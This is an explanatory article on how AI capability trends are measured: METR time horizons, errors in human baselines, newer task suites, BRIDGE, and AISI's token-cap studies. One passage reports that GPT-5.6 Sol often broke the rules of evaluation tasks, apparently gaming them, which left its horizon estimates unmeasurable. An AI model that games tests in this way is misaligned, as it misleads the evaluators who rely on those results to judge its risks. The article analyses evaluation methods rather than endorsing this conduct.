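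Barry found this effect in the real data. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks. When Barry counted all its failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Barry also tried other reasonable curves, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. The version that best predicted results on task families left out of the fit used the same slope for every model and put Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at a little over eight hours.

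Errors in the human times also cause problems. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. With random errors this large, the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those that METR has overestimated, just as the highest scorers on an exam are disproportionately those who had a lucky day. If a task recorded as 20 hours really takes eight, a model that solves it gets too much credit.

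To see how much this matters, Barry added more random error to the task lengths, measured how far the horizons rose, and extended the relationship back to zero error. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. Extrapolating beyond the data like this is risky, and in some simulations the added error made no difference. Overall, Barry thinks correcting the noise might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but that any reduction from 0 to 60% is possible.

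A cruder check suggests that exaggerated task lengths are only part of the explanation. Barry counted every task longer than eight hours as exactly eight hours long, and recent models' horizons fell by only 10–15%. Some horizons stayed above eight hours, so they don't depend on a few tasks whose lengths were greatly overestimated.

Opus 4.6 also did unusually well on the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite. Without them, its horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR found little evidence that the model had seen the answers in training. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the main group responsible for the difference. These are five machine-learning problems in which the aim is to make something work as well as possible, and Opus 4.6 is good at such problems elsewhere too.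 It is more likely that a handful of tasks has a large influence on the estimate.

If Barry both leaves out the public tasks and corrects for noise, the estimate falls to 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the published figure and almost exactly at the bottom of the published interval. That estimate is cautious, but it would be a mistake to treat it as the best one, because some errors probably lower the estimate rather than raise it.

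METR's human times leave out people who failed. Someone who gives up after nine hours might have needed twenty, so the average of the successful times may be too short, which would make the models' horizons too short as well. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. This is about as large as Barry's correction for noise, but in the opposite direction. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A consistent error in those times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

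None of the variations that ErnestScribbler tried changed the doubling time by more than 10%, because an error that affects all models alike leaves the ratios between their horizons unchanged. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any single horizon, though perhaps less trustworthy than this result suggests. All the variations used METR's existing tasks, and changing the tasks had moved the post-2023 doubling time by about 20%. ErnestScribbler also could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. If METR had, the recorded times would understate the difficulty of long tasks, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

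Someone trying to rule out a dangerous capability should care most about the top of the interval. Barry's corrections are a good reason to doubt that Opus 4.6's horizon was 12 hours, but they can't show that it was below 30, because the suite has no tasks longer than that.

### When a rise in hours is a jump in ability

A tenfold rise in horizon takes up the same distance on METR's chart wherever it starts. That would be fair if every doubling of human time made a task harder for AI by the same amount, as METR's formula assumes. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption using 26 models' results on the 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, and assumed only that difficulty never fell as human time rose.

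Over most of the range, the difficulty of this suite's tasks for models rose roughly with the logarithm of the time humans needed. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, however, it hardly rose. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold rises. Models of GPT-4's generation were in this flat region, with horizons of a few minutes. Some of the progress the chart shows just after them was probably a small gain in ability that produced a large gain in horizon.

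The new curves predicted held-out results better than the standard curves on all twelve of Nguyen and Fithian's measures. For the strongest models, though, the two kinds of curve nearly coincide, so the reanalysis barely changes the figures for models such as Opus 4.6. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each model's ability directly, without converting it to hours. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996). METR's chart therefore seems to track ability well, even where the label in minutes is misleading.

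Nobody knows how difficulty changes with task length beyond 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian warn that it could level off again or rise unusually steeply. If it hardly rises between 30 and 300 hours, a slightly better model could gain hundreds of hours of horizon. If it rises steeply, a major advance might add only a few hours.

Cotra's reason to expect a flat stretch is that many very long projects may be collections of shorter tasks. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide because each step depends on the one before, but a team can usually split a month-long software project into pieces and work on them in parallel. METR already excludes the obvious collections by counting a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. If most long projects could be divided as cleanly, an AI that reliably did 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts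 that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project well enough might itself be a two-month task. Still, Cotra guessed in March that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of 2026, if anyone could measure them.

Working out why agents fail might also help predict how they would do on tasks longer than any in the test. Some analysts have treated METR's curve as a survival curve, like those that show how many patients are still alive each year. The philosopher Toby Ord first proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failing for each minute the task would take a human, and later concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. If Ord's later view is right, an agent that gets through the first day of a task has a good chance of getting through the second.

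Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the curve can't support this conclusion. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 50% risk of failure per hour and the other half carry a 5% risk. The agent then succeeds on 44% of four-hour tasks and 33% of eight-hour tasks. The risk within each task is constant, but it seems to fall sharply because the success rate drops by 56 percentage points over the first four hours of task length and by only 11 over the next four. The drop slows because almost all the longer tasks that the agent still passes come from the low-risk half.

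Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information. Using METR's data, Zhao found evidence against a constant or falling risk for five leading models tested on the first suite, but only under assumptions that can't be checked with the data. On version 1.1, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. An evaluator needs two-day tasks to find out how an agent performs on the second day.

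### Three estimates for one model

In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on version 1.1 and got time-horizon estimates that differed by more than a factor of twenty. Sol often broke the rules of the tasks, and METR detected this more often than in any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold.

METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules. For Sol, this gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted those runs as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours, at least nine times the length of the longest task. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end of which is more than five years of full-time work. That interval is so wide because Sol broke the rules in every run of several long tasks, which were among the few tasks that could have narrowed the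 estimate.

Each way of counting the runs that broke the rules measures something different, because such a run doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. METR had too few long tasks to drop these runs and still have enough data, so the result depended largely on how it counted them. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

METR still had to decide whether Sol was dangerously capable. It concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, and that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based these conclusions on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The scores are evidence about Sol itself, but the trend is weaker support, because using it to predict a new model's capabilities assumes there has been no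 jump, which was part of what METR needed to find out.

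## What longer and less easily scored tasks showed

If METR's old suite missed a jump, longer tasks should show that a model the old suite could only place above 16 hours is in fact far above the trend. METR has run something close to this experiment. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published results from a new suite, TH2, whose longest tasks would take people far longer than any in the old one. They also tested models on open-ended tasks that no program can score, and the models did much worse on those.

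### The trend on METR's new suite

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the length of task the best models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

A 40-hour working week is longer than the horizon that METR's two earlier estimates predict for September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra was setting records. Claude Opus 4.5, the last leading model that the old suite measured with reasonable precision, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025, about ten months earlier. From that starting point, METR's original estimate for the years since 2019, a doubling time of seven months, predicts a best horizon of about 14 hours. Its January estimate for models released since 2023, a doubling time of 131 days, predicts 27 hours.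 A doubling time of 3.6 months gives 37 hours, but the new results helped to set that figure, so the match with a 40-hour week is partly circular.

Astra is therefore well above the long-run trend and less than three months ahead of the faster trend since 2023. The uncertainty about Opus 4.5's horizon is easily large enough to explain the second gap. The models that reached the old ceiling fit the same line. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the best horizon would have been about 9 hours when Opus 4.6 came out and 15 hours when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, both within METR's intervals for those models.

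Results on the longer tasks suggest that the recent trend continued rather than broke. They can't rule out a jump by a single model, because the old intervals were so wide. A firmer test would compare the same models' horizons on both suites, since changing the tasks can alone shift a horizon substantially.

Forecasters can still misjudge a trend that continues. In January Cotra guessed that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, and gave only a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours.

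The new doubling time also doesn't show that progress has accelerated. It is 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is 16% shorter than the previous estimate of 131 days. But when METR enlarged its first suite, the estimate fell by 20% with no change in the models, so the new tasks could account for the whole difference.

The weakest part of TH2 is probably its human times, most of which are estimates. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains why measuring them is so hard. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it.

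As ErnestScribbler found on the old suite, errors that affect all human times alike barely change the doubling time. Errors that grow with task length are more serious. Going from a 5-hour horizon to a 40-hour one takes three doublings. If the tasks marked as 40 hours really take people 20, the increase is only two doublings, and a doubling time of 3.6 months becomes 5.4. People have little experience estimating how long a stranger would need for a month-long job, so an error this large is quite possible.

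A partial check on this is to plot how hard each task is for models against how long it takes people. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing such plots with time horizons, especially when a suite adds longer tasks. If the longer tasks fall on the same line as the shorter ones, another doubling of the time horizon means roughly what earlier doublings did. If they don't, either the human times are wrong or difficulty changes at that length, and the plot can't show which.

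METR has also judged a recent model without using a horizon. In its summary of a pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", or tasks whose results can be checked. It based this mainly on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. The aim of such a speedrun is to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible, so a better model can still get a faster time when a pass-or-fail task would give both models a pass. But one task is narrow evidence for the size of an improvement, and the rest of the evidence came from the developer.

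### Rebuilding a 16,000-line program

Epoch AI's MirrorCode asks models to rebuild existing programs, which lets test-makers create very long tasks with little effort. The original program gives the correct output for any input, so a script can do the scoring, and test-makers can make the task harder by choosing a larger program. Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a toolkit of about 16,000 lines.

Epoch estimated that this would take an engineer weeks without AI, but nobody timed an engineer doing it. Getting human baselines for MirrorCode proved impossible, and programmers are now generally reluctant to do long jobs without AI help. The length of the program is a poor substitute for a measured time, because writing 16,000 lines would take 80 working days at 200 finished lines a day but only 16 at 1,000.

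The result is compatible with METR's 12-hour horizon for the same model. Suppose the toolkit is two weeks' work, or 80 hours. With the slope used in the previous section, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed at about 16% of such tasks, and a model with a 66-hour horizon, the top of METR's interval, would succeed at 46%. One success on a task this long is therefore only mild evidence that METR's estimate was too low. It does show that the model could do at least one task much longer than any in METR's suite at the time.

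Rebuilding a program is also easier than most work of the same length, because the program's behavior is already specified and the model can check its output against the right answer as it works. A toolkit can be split into parts, which seems to fit Cotra's suspicion that many long projects are collections of shorter ones. Success on MirrorCode may therefore reflect patience and accuracy more than planning.

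### Measuring difficulty without timing people

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, work out how long a task would take a person from which models can do it. They use a version of item response theory with one extra number for each task:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

As before, *θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the task's difficulty, while *a* is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Liu and colleagues fit this formula to many models' results on several benchmarks at once. About half of the possible model-task pairs had results, and deleting half of those results barely changed the estimated difficulties.

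So far the difficulties have no units. To turn them into hours, the method uses the 170 tasks in METR's first suite, which already had human times, and fits a straight line:

log(human time) = slope × *b* + intercept

The fit is good (*R*² = 0.81). Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies human time by 2.26, so a task three units harder than a one-hour task should take people about eleven and a half hours. The same line estimates human time for any task on the scale, even one that no person has tried.

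Liu and colleagues checked the predictions on Cybench, a set of hacking competition problems for which the organisers had recorded how long the first human team took. About 92% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the recorded times. They also asked two language models to guess the times from the task descriptions. The models got the order right but consistently guessed too high. This is a slight reason for caution about any suite that relies on guessed times, although people may make different errors.

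BRIDGE finds that time horizons double about every six months, close to METR's original estimate of seven. This is weaker confirmation than an independent estimate would be, because BRIDGE bases its task times on METR's tasks. The two agree less on the horizons themselves. BRIDGE estimates a horizon of roughly two hours for the best model of late 2025. On its first task suite, METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, which BRIDGE ranks above Gemini 3 Pro, although METR's confidence interval just includes two hours.

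A more basic limitation for an evaluator worried about a jump is that BRIDGE can't estimate the length of tasks that every existing model fails. The best-fitting difficulty *b* for such a task is infinite, just as the best-fitting ability for a model with a perfect score is infinite. Liu and colleagues left out the Cybench tasks that no model solved because their difficulty estimates would be unreliable. BRIDGE can therefore save money on timing people for tasks within the range of existing models, but not for the harder tasks an evaluator needs to prepare for the next model.

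Another option is to measure a task's difficulty in money, as the cost of human labour plus the cost of AI computation. If a specialist on $100 an hour finishes a job in ten hours with $300 of AI help, its difficulty is $1,300. The specialist can work as usual, with agents, so recruitment is easier than for an unaided baseline. This measure also works for jobs that several people share, and it gives an expert's hour more weight than a beginner's. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 of computation a day on coding agents. A measure based only on human hours would miss that spending.

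The drawback of measuring a job by what it costs to do with AI agents is that agents get cheaper and better, so the same job costs less each year. Evaluators can partly correct for this by pricing a new set of tasks every few months and keeping the sets separate. But the cost still depends partly on the agents used to do the job, which makes it an awkward measure for later agents. What a job costs to do is also different from what someone will pay for it. The prices listed in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of real freelance software jobs, were a poor guide to how hard the jobs were for AI.

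A vague problem that takes a person two hours is probably harder for a model than a tidy one that takes just as long, so human time probably doesn't capture everything that makes a task hard. A suite that picks its tasks by length, and ends up with mostly tidy ones because those are easy to score, would then overstate how well models do on two-hour work in general.

### Tasks that need judgement

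METR included some vaguer tasks in its November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the staff found none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR chose tasks like these because automating AI research would require judgement, for instance about which direction to pursue, as well as coding.

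A score of zero doesn't show how far the models are from passing, just as full marks don't show how far they are above the test's limit. METR's graded ratings give more information. A year earlier every model was "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, and Claude Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar". That bar must be lower than being useful to METR, or the two findings would conflict. The models are improving at this task, but there are too few tasks and the grades are too coarse to calculate a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish.

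Progress might be slower on tasks that are hard to score because developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a program can tell whether an attempt succeeded. Epoch AI looked for a recent speed-up in AI progress and found it on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It warns that other kinds of work may not have sped up in the same way. Its evidence for this difference is thin, because the measure that showed no speed-up had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

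In follow-up work to its first paper, METR found that agents' performance "drops substantially" when the score reflects the quality of the whole piece of work and not only an automatic check. Part of the gap therefore comes from work that passes its tests but that a colleague wouldn't accept. Human scoring adds noise, because people often disagree about whether somebody did a job well, as Lee points out.

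Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist long sceptical of forecasts of fast AI progress, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

Two days before METR's update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described how coding agents were performing in the company's own research. The models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original suite, and their success varies widely by type of task. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. Under METR's formula, a gap that large would normally require one set of tasks to be sixteen times as long as the other.

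In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses these figures and similar ones from Google to argue that the well-known forecasts are far too high. Naam puts the horizon on real work at an 80% success rate at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes for Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models are 33 and 41 times longer. The horizons in AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress, are more than 100 times longer.

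The size of the gap depends heavily on what Naam compares. The ratio of 33 implies a test horizon of about 9 hours for OpenAI's models. For the strongest models on 1 September, Naam extrapolates 26.7 hours, which raises the ratios to 133 and 177. Both test horizons are converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score; METR measured neither. The 9-hour horizon looks more realistic. METR's 80% horizons have usually been a quarter to a sixth as long as its 50% horizons, so if Astra's working-week horizon is a 50% horizon, its 80% horizon should be between 7 and 10 hours.

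Even the ratio of 33 compares different quantities. METR's human times come from outsiders, so a task that takes 16 minutes for an OpenAI researcher who knows the code could be an hour or longer on METR's scale. Employees also choose which jobs to give an agent, and their choices need not resemble METR's suite. Success is also harder to define. The Rundown AI, describing OpenAI data that ran to August, notes that the success charts left out uncertain outcomes and that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

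The 80% threshold adds to the problem because some tasks may be impossible, an objection Naam takes up in an addendum. If no one can do 15% of the jobs employees assign, perhaps because the idea behind them is wrong, an agent must succeed at 94% of the possible jobs to succeed at 80% of them all. With the slope used earlier, this cuts the measured 80% horizon to a fifth, with no change in the agent's ability, but cuts the 50% horizon only to two-thirds. If more than 20% of the jobs are impossible, no agent can have an 80% horizon.

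A comparison at 50% is therefore fairer. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours on their own, which suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two or three hours. A working week is 13 to 20 times longer. Differences in how well people know the code probably explain some of that difference, but are unlikely to explain all of it, given what METR found about tidy tasks and automatic scoring. METR had also warned that horizons across all economically valuable work would range over several orders of magnitude, and a factor of 33 is about one and a half orders of magnitude.

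The automatically scored tests are still valid for what they measure. On tasks with checkable results, models have kept improving at a steady exponential rate, both on the old set and on a new set of much longer tasks. Some dangerous capabilities also have checkable results. An attacker can tell whether their code has opened the file server, can usually try again if it hasn't, and doesn't need a colleague to approve the code's style. For a capability like that, a horizon of a working week on tidy tasks is more relevant than a 16-minute horizon at OpenAI.

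Automated AI research is a harder case because it mixes both kinds of work. An agent can test thousands of small changes to a training program by timing each one, but may still be poor at deciding which experiments are worth running. It might also do well on textbook versions of a research problem yet fail to improve algorithms that specialists have spent years refining. To rule out fully automated research, an evaluator would need good evidence about judgement, which for now comes from a few tasks on which the best model has just reached the borderline.

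## How token budgets hide what newer models can do

An expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network. AISI found that no model could complete it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI caps its shorter cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens. Under that cap, even the models able to finish the attack would have failed, and their scores would have looked like those of a model that got stuck.

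### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

AISI compared how long a person takes to complete a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it, for 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's own cyber tasks. In both sets, tasks that take people longer needed more tokens. Wasteful agents can't be the whole explanation, because the comparison uses only the success that took the fewest tokens on each task. A longer task has more files to read, more commands to run and more mistakes to undo. Token counts vary widely around the trend, though, and AISI has looked only at cyber and software tasks.

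When a run reaches the cap, the evaluator scores it as a failure. In the file-server example from the first section, two of the five runs succeeded and two hit the cap. With unlimited tokens, both of the stopped runs might have succeeded, or neither, so the success rate would have been between 40% and 80%. The evaluator reported 40%. Reporting how many runs hit the cap would have let readers work out the upper figure too, without any extra testing.

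A cap can also make two very different models look alike. Suppose a suite has sixty tasks, ten each at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours of human work, and that agents need a million tokens per hour of human work. Given enough tokens, model A can solve every task up to four hours and model B every task up to 16 hours. Both keep working until they solve the task or reach the cap.

| Token cap | Tasks model A solves | Tasks model B solves |
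|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 20 | 20 |
| 5 million | 30 | 30 |
| 10 million | 30 | 40 |
| 20 million | 30 | 50 |
| 50 million | 30 | 50 |

The models tie at 2.5 million tokens, and the records of how the runs ended don't distinguish them, because both models hit the cap on the other forty tasks. They still tie at 5 million, and B pulls ahead only at 10 million. The 32-hour tasks need 32 million tokens, so the budget no longer explains B's failures on them when the cap is 50 million.

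A tight cap can also show a gap between models that disappears at a larger budget. Suppose model C can solve the same tasks as A with half the tokens. At the 2.5-million-token cap, C solves 30 tasks to A's 20 because the four-hour tasks fit, but at 50 million the two models tie. A score under a tight cap therefore depends on how many tokens a model needs as well as on what it can do.

### Reading a capability curve

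McFadyen and colleagues draw a capability curve by recording each run's best score *s* and the number of tokens *κ* it had used when it first reached that score. At a budget of *t* tokens, a run counts as *s* if *κ* ≤ *t* and as zero otherwise. The curve *C*(*t*) is the average of these values over all runs. For pass-or-fail tasks, it is the share of runs that succeeded within *t* tokens, so one set of long runs also gives the score at every lower cap.

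The curve can't fall, because a run that has succeeded stays counted. *C*(cap) is therefore a lower bound on the score that the same model would get with a larger budget and the same set-up. How far below the true limit it lies depends on what the curve would have done next, and the best available clue is its slope at the cap. McFadyen and colleagues calculate the slope from the last doubling of the budget:

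*g* = [*C*(cap) − *C*(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

This gives percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They treat a curve as having levelled off if *g* is below 1.

On cyber tasks, AISI and the security company Irregular found that each doubling of the token budget raised scores by roughly the same number of points. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that the number of tokens a model needs to solve a given task varies little from run to run on a logarithmic scale. So each task goes from almost never solved to usually solved over a narrow range of budgets, and many of these abrupt changes add up to a smooth curve. In the table above, each doubling from 5 to 20 million tokens brings ten more tasks within B's budget.

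The shape of the curve therefore depends partly on the suite. If the longest tasks in the example took four hours, B's curve would level off at 4 million tokens with every task solved, and the evaluator would learn nothing from raising the cap further. A curve that levels off near the maximum score probably means the suite has no harder tasks. One that levels off at a low score is better evidence of a limit in the model, or at least in the model and its scaffold together.

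### What happened when AISI raised the caps

In a study published in June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues at AISI tested six models on five benchmarks. The models ranged from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, both from 2025, to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both from early 2026. Three of the benchmarks give the model a computer: TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) and FrontierMath. The other two, Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, require only written answers. HealthBench scores replies to medical questions against checklists written by doctors.

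The study also reuses AISI's earlier runs on The Last Ones and 71 narrower cyber tasks, for a total of seven benchmarks and twelve models. Each model attempted each task five times. On the five main benchmarks, it made five more attempts under a different rule about whether it could find out if its answer was right. The gains below combine both sets of attempts.

The usual caps were hard to establish because 42 of the 61 published reports the team examined gave no token limit. For TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, the team converted time or step limits into tokens, which produced a range. The new caps were about 10 to 600 times the lower end of the usual budgets. But the team calculated the gains from the upper end, and for the two software benchmarks the new caps were less than twice that upper figure.

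| Benchmark | Usual cap (upper end) | New cap | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

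The last column is the average gain divided by the number of tenfold increases between the two caps. The gain of 1.3 points on TerminalBench is weak evidence that the usual cap is high enough, because the cap rose by only 37%. At that rate, a tenfold rise would add about nine points, not far short of FrontierMath. That estimate is rough because it extrapolates from a small change. Also, the usual cap of 7.3 million tokens corresponds to the longest time limit on TerminalBench, 3.3 hours, while the median limit is 15 minutes, so for most tasks the new cap was an increase of much more than 37%. AISI's own summary of the work reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

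The FrontierMath result is uncertain because McFadyen and colleagues used only the twelve public problems. The gain of 11.7 points amounts to less than one and a half problems, and they give a margin of ±11 points.

At the new caps, performance was still rising for all six models on TerminalBench and for all ten models on the narrow cyber tasks, where the cap was 50 million tokens. About 8% of the cyber tasks were solved only in runs longer than 10 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam, most models levelled off between the usual cap and the new one. Results on SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern.

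On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and raising the budget more than 600-fold added a third of a point. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running its code or trying out an exploit. A model answering a medical question without tools can't run such checks. The scoring may also be part of the explanation, because the grader was GPT-4o-mini, a small older model that may not have been able to recognise a better answer. Models also improved on their first answers when they could resubmit, so longer runs alone did not bring out all of their ability.

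The share of runs that hit the token limit shows how much a higher limit could have raised scores. When models were told whether their answers were right, 68.7% of SWE-Bench Pro runs succeeded and only 0.3% hit the limit, so unlimited tokens could have raised the score to 69.0% at most. In nearly all the other runs, the model kept submitting the same answer until the scaffold stopped it. On TerminalBench, 65.8% of runs succeeded and 13.2% hit the limit, so the score could have reached 79.0% at most. The token cap therefore doesn't explain why SWE-Bench Pro scores levelled off, but the models might still have done better with a scaffold that made them start afresh when they got stuck.

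Performance may keep improving as token budgets grow, but more slowly. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All of them improved throughout, but by the largest budgets they had fallen behind the simpler method of spending the tokens on separate attempts and keeping the best answer. If one set has ten times as many attempts as another, the odds are ten to one that the larger set contains the best attempt. Ten-to-one odds equal 400 points on the Elo scale used in chess, so separate attempts gain 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. By the end, the agents were gaining less than that, so extending a straight line from the early part of a curve could easily overestimate what a very long run would achieve.

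### What newer models gain from a larger budget

A low token cap can skew comparisons between models when some gain more from extra tokens than others. McFadyen and colleagues found that whether newer models gain more depends on the benchmark. On the narrow cyber tasks, newer models tended to gain more from each tenfold increase in tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between release date and gain. The correlation was 0.6 on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, and between −0.07 and 0.2 on SWE-Bench Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, which is little or no relationship.

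*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, also reports mixed results. Performance levelled off at some number of tokens in every release period, and that number grew over time, but the gain per token showed no consistent trend. A token cap that was once high enough can therefore become too low, even if newer models use each extra token no better than older ones did.

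Most of the improvement between generations came from models solving new tasks and succeeding more often on tasks they could already solve. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two runs solved it. Between the oldest and newest models, the chance that a cyber task of average difficulty was within reach rose by about 49 percentage points. The rise was 63 points on FrontierMath and under 4 points on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models also solved the tasks within their reach more consistently, except on HealthBench. On SWE-Bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, consistency improved by more points than reach did.

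Newer models also use fewer tokens on some tasks, which works in the other direction because they can fit more tasks under the same cap. On cyber tasks within their reach, the newest models needed about a quarter of the output tokens that the oldest did. On TerminalBench they needed about two-thirds, and on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam there was no clear saving. So a fixed cap understates progress only when new models take on longer tasks faster than they reduce the tokens needed for each one. AISI also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

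Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* cautions that a new model may use more tokens because it can do larger jobs, not because it gets more out of extra tokens on any given job. Models A and B both need a million tokens per hour of human work, so they differ only in the size of the jobs they can do. The post tentatively attributes most of the progress in 2025 to larger jobs, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A low token cap still hides this kind of progress, because the larger jobs don't fit within it.

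### Cyber time horizons at two caps

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon on cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, using an 80% success rate and a cap of 2.5 million tokens. Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. Leaving out any one model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI then tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and both were well above the trend.

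AISI couldn't tell how far above, because its suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest being 12 hours. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt. AISI also said it was unclear whether the two models marked a new, faster trend or a one-off break from the old one.

When AISI removed the cap, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth task every time too. AISI kept the cap because without it there were too few failures to calculate horizons. But under the cap, a model can lengthen its horizon just by using fewer tokens, as model C would, so the trend combines growing ability with more efficient use of tokens.

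By July AISI could estimate horizons at larger budgets by fitting the success curve with a penalty on extreme values, which can keep an estimate finite when a model has few failures. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, and the horizon at the frontier from about 2 hours to 14. Fourteen hours is longer than any task in the suite as AISI described it in May, so the figure probably depends partly on the assumed curve, and the size of the change is much less certain than its direction.

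The higher cap also made progress look faster. For the same set of models, released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. That difference would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9, but this is only an illustration because the 4.7-month estimate covers a longer period. An official who planned around the slower trend would have been relying partly on the lower cap, which AISI chose to keep its results comparable.

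A separate study of hacking tasks, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, found a similar effect. Rerunning GPT-5.3 Codex's failures with 10 million tokens raised its 50% horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Some of that gain may be luck, because the model got a second chance at the tasks it had failed but didn't have to repeat the ones it had passed.

### How many tokens an hour of human work needs

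To set a token cap for week-long tasks, an evaluator needs to know how quickly token use grows with the time a person would need. AISI describes the relationship as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. It says an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour and billions on one that takes a week.

These figures are inconsistent if tokens are proportional to human time raised to that exponent. In AISI's illustration, going from a minute to an hour multiplies human time by 60 and tokens by about 1,000, which requires an exponent of log 1,000 / log 60, or 1.7. AISI doesn't state which variable it fitted to which. If human time is proportional to tokens raised to the power 0.7, tokens grow as human time to the power 1/0.7, or about 1.4, which is closer to 1.7. The table starts from 5,000 tokens for a one-minute task.

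| Reading of the exponent | One-hour task | 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens grow as time^0.7 | 88,000 | 1.2 million |
| Tokens grow in proportion to time | 300,000 | 12 million |
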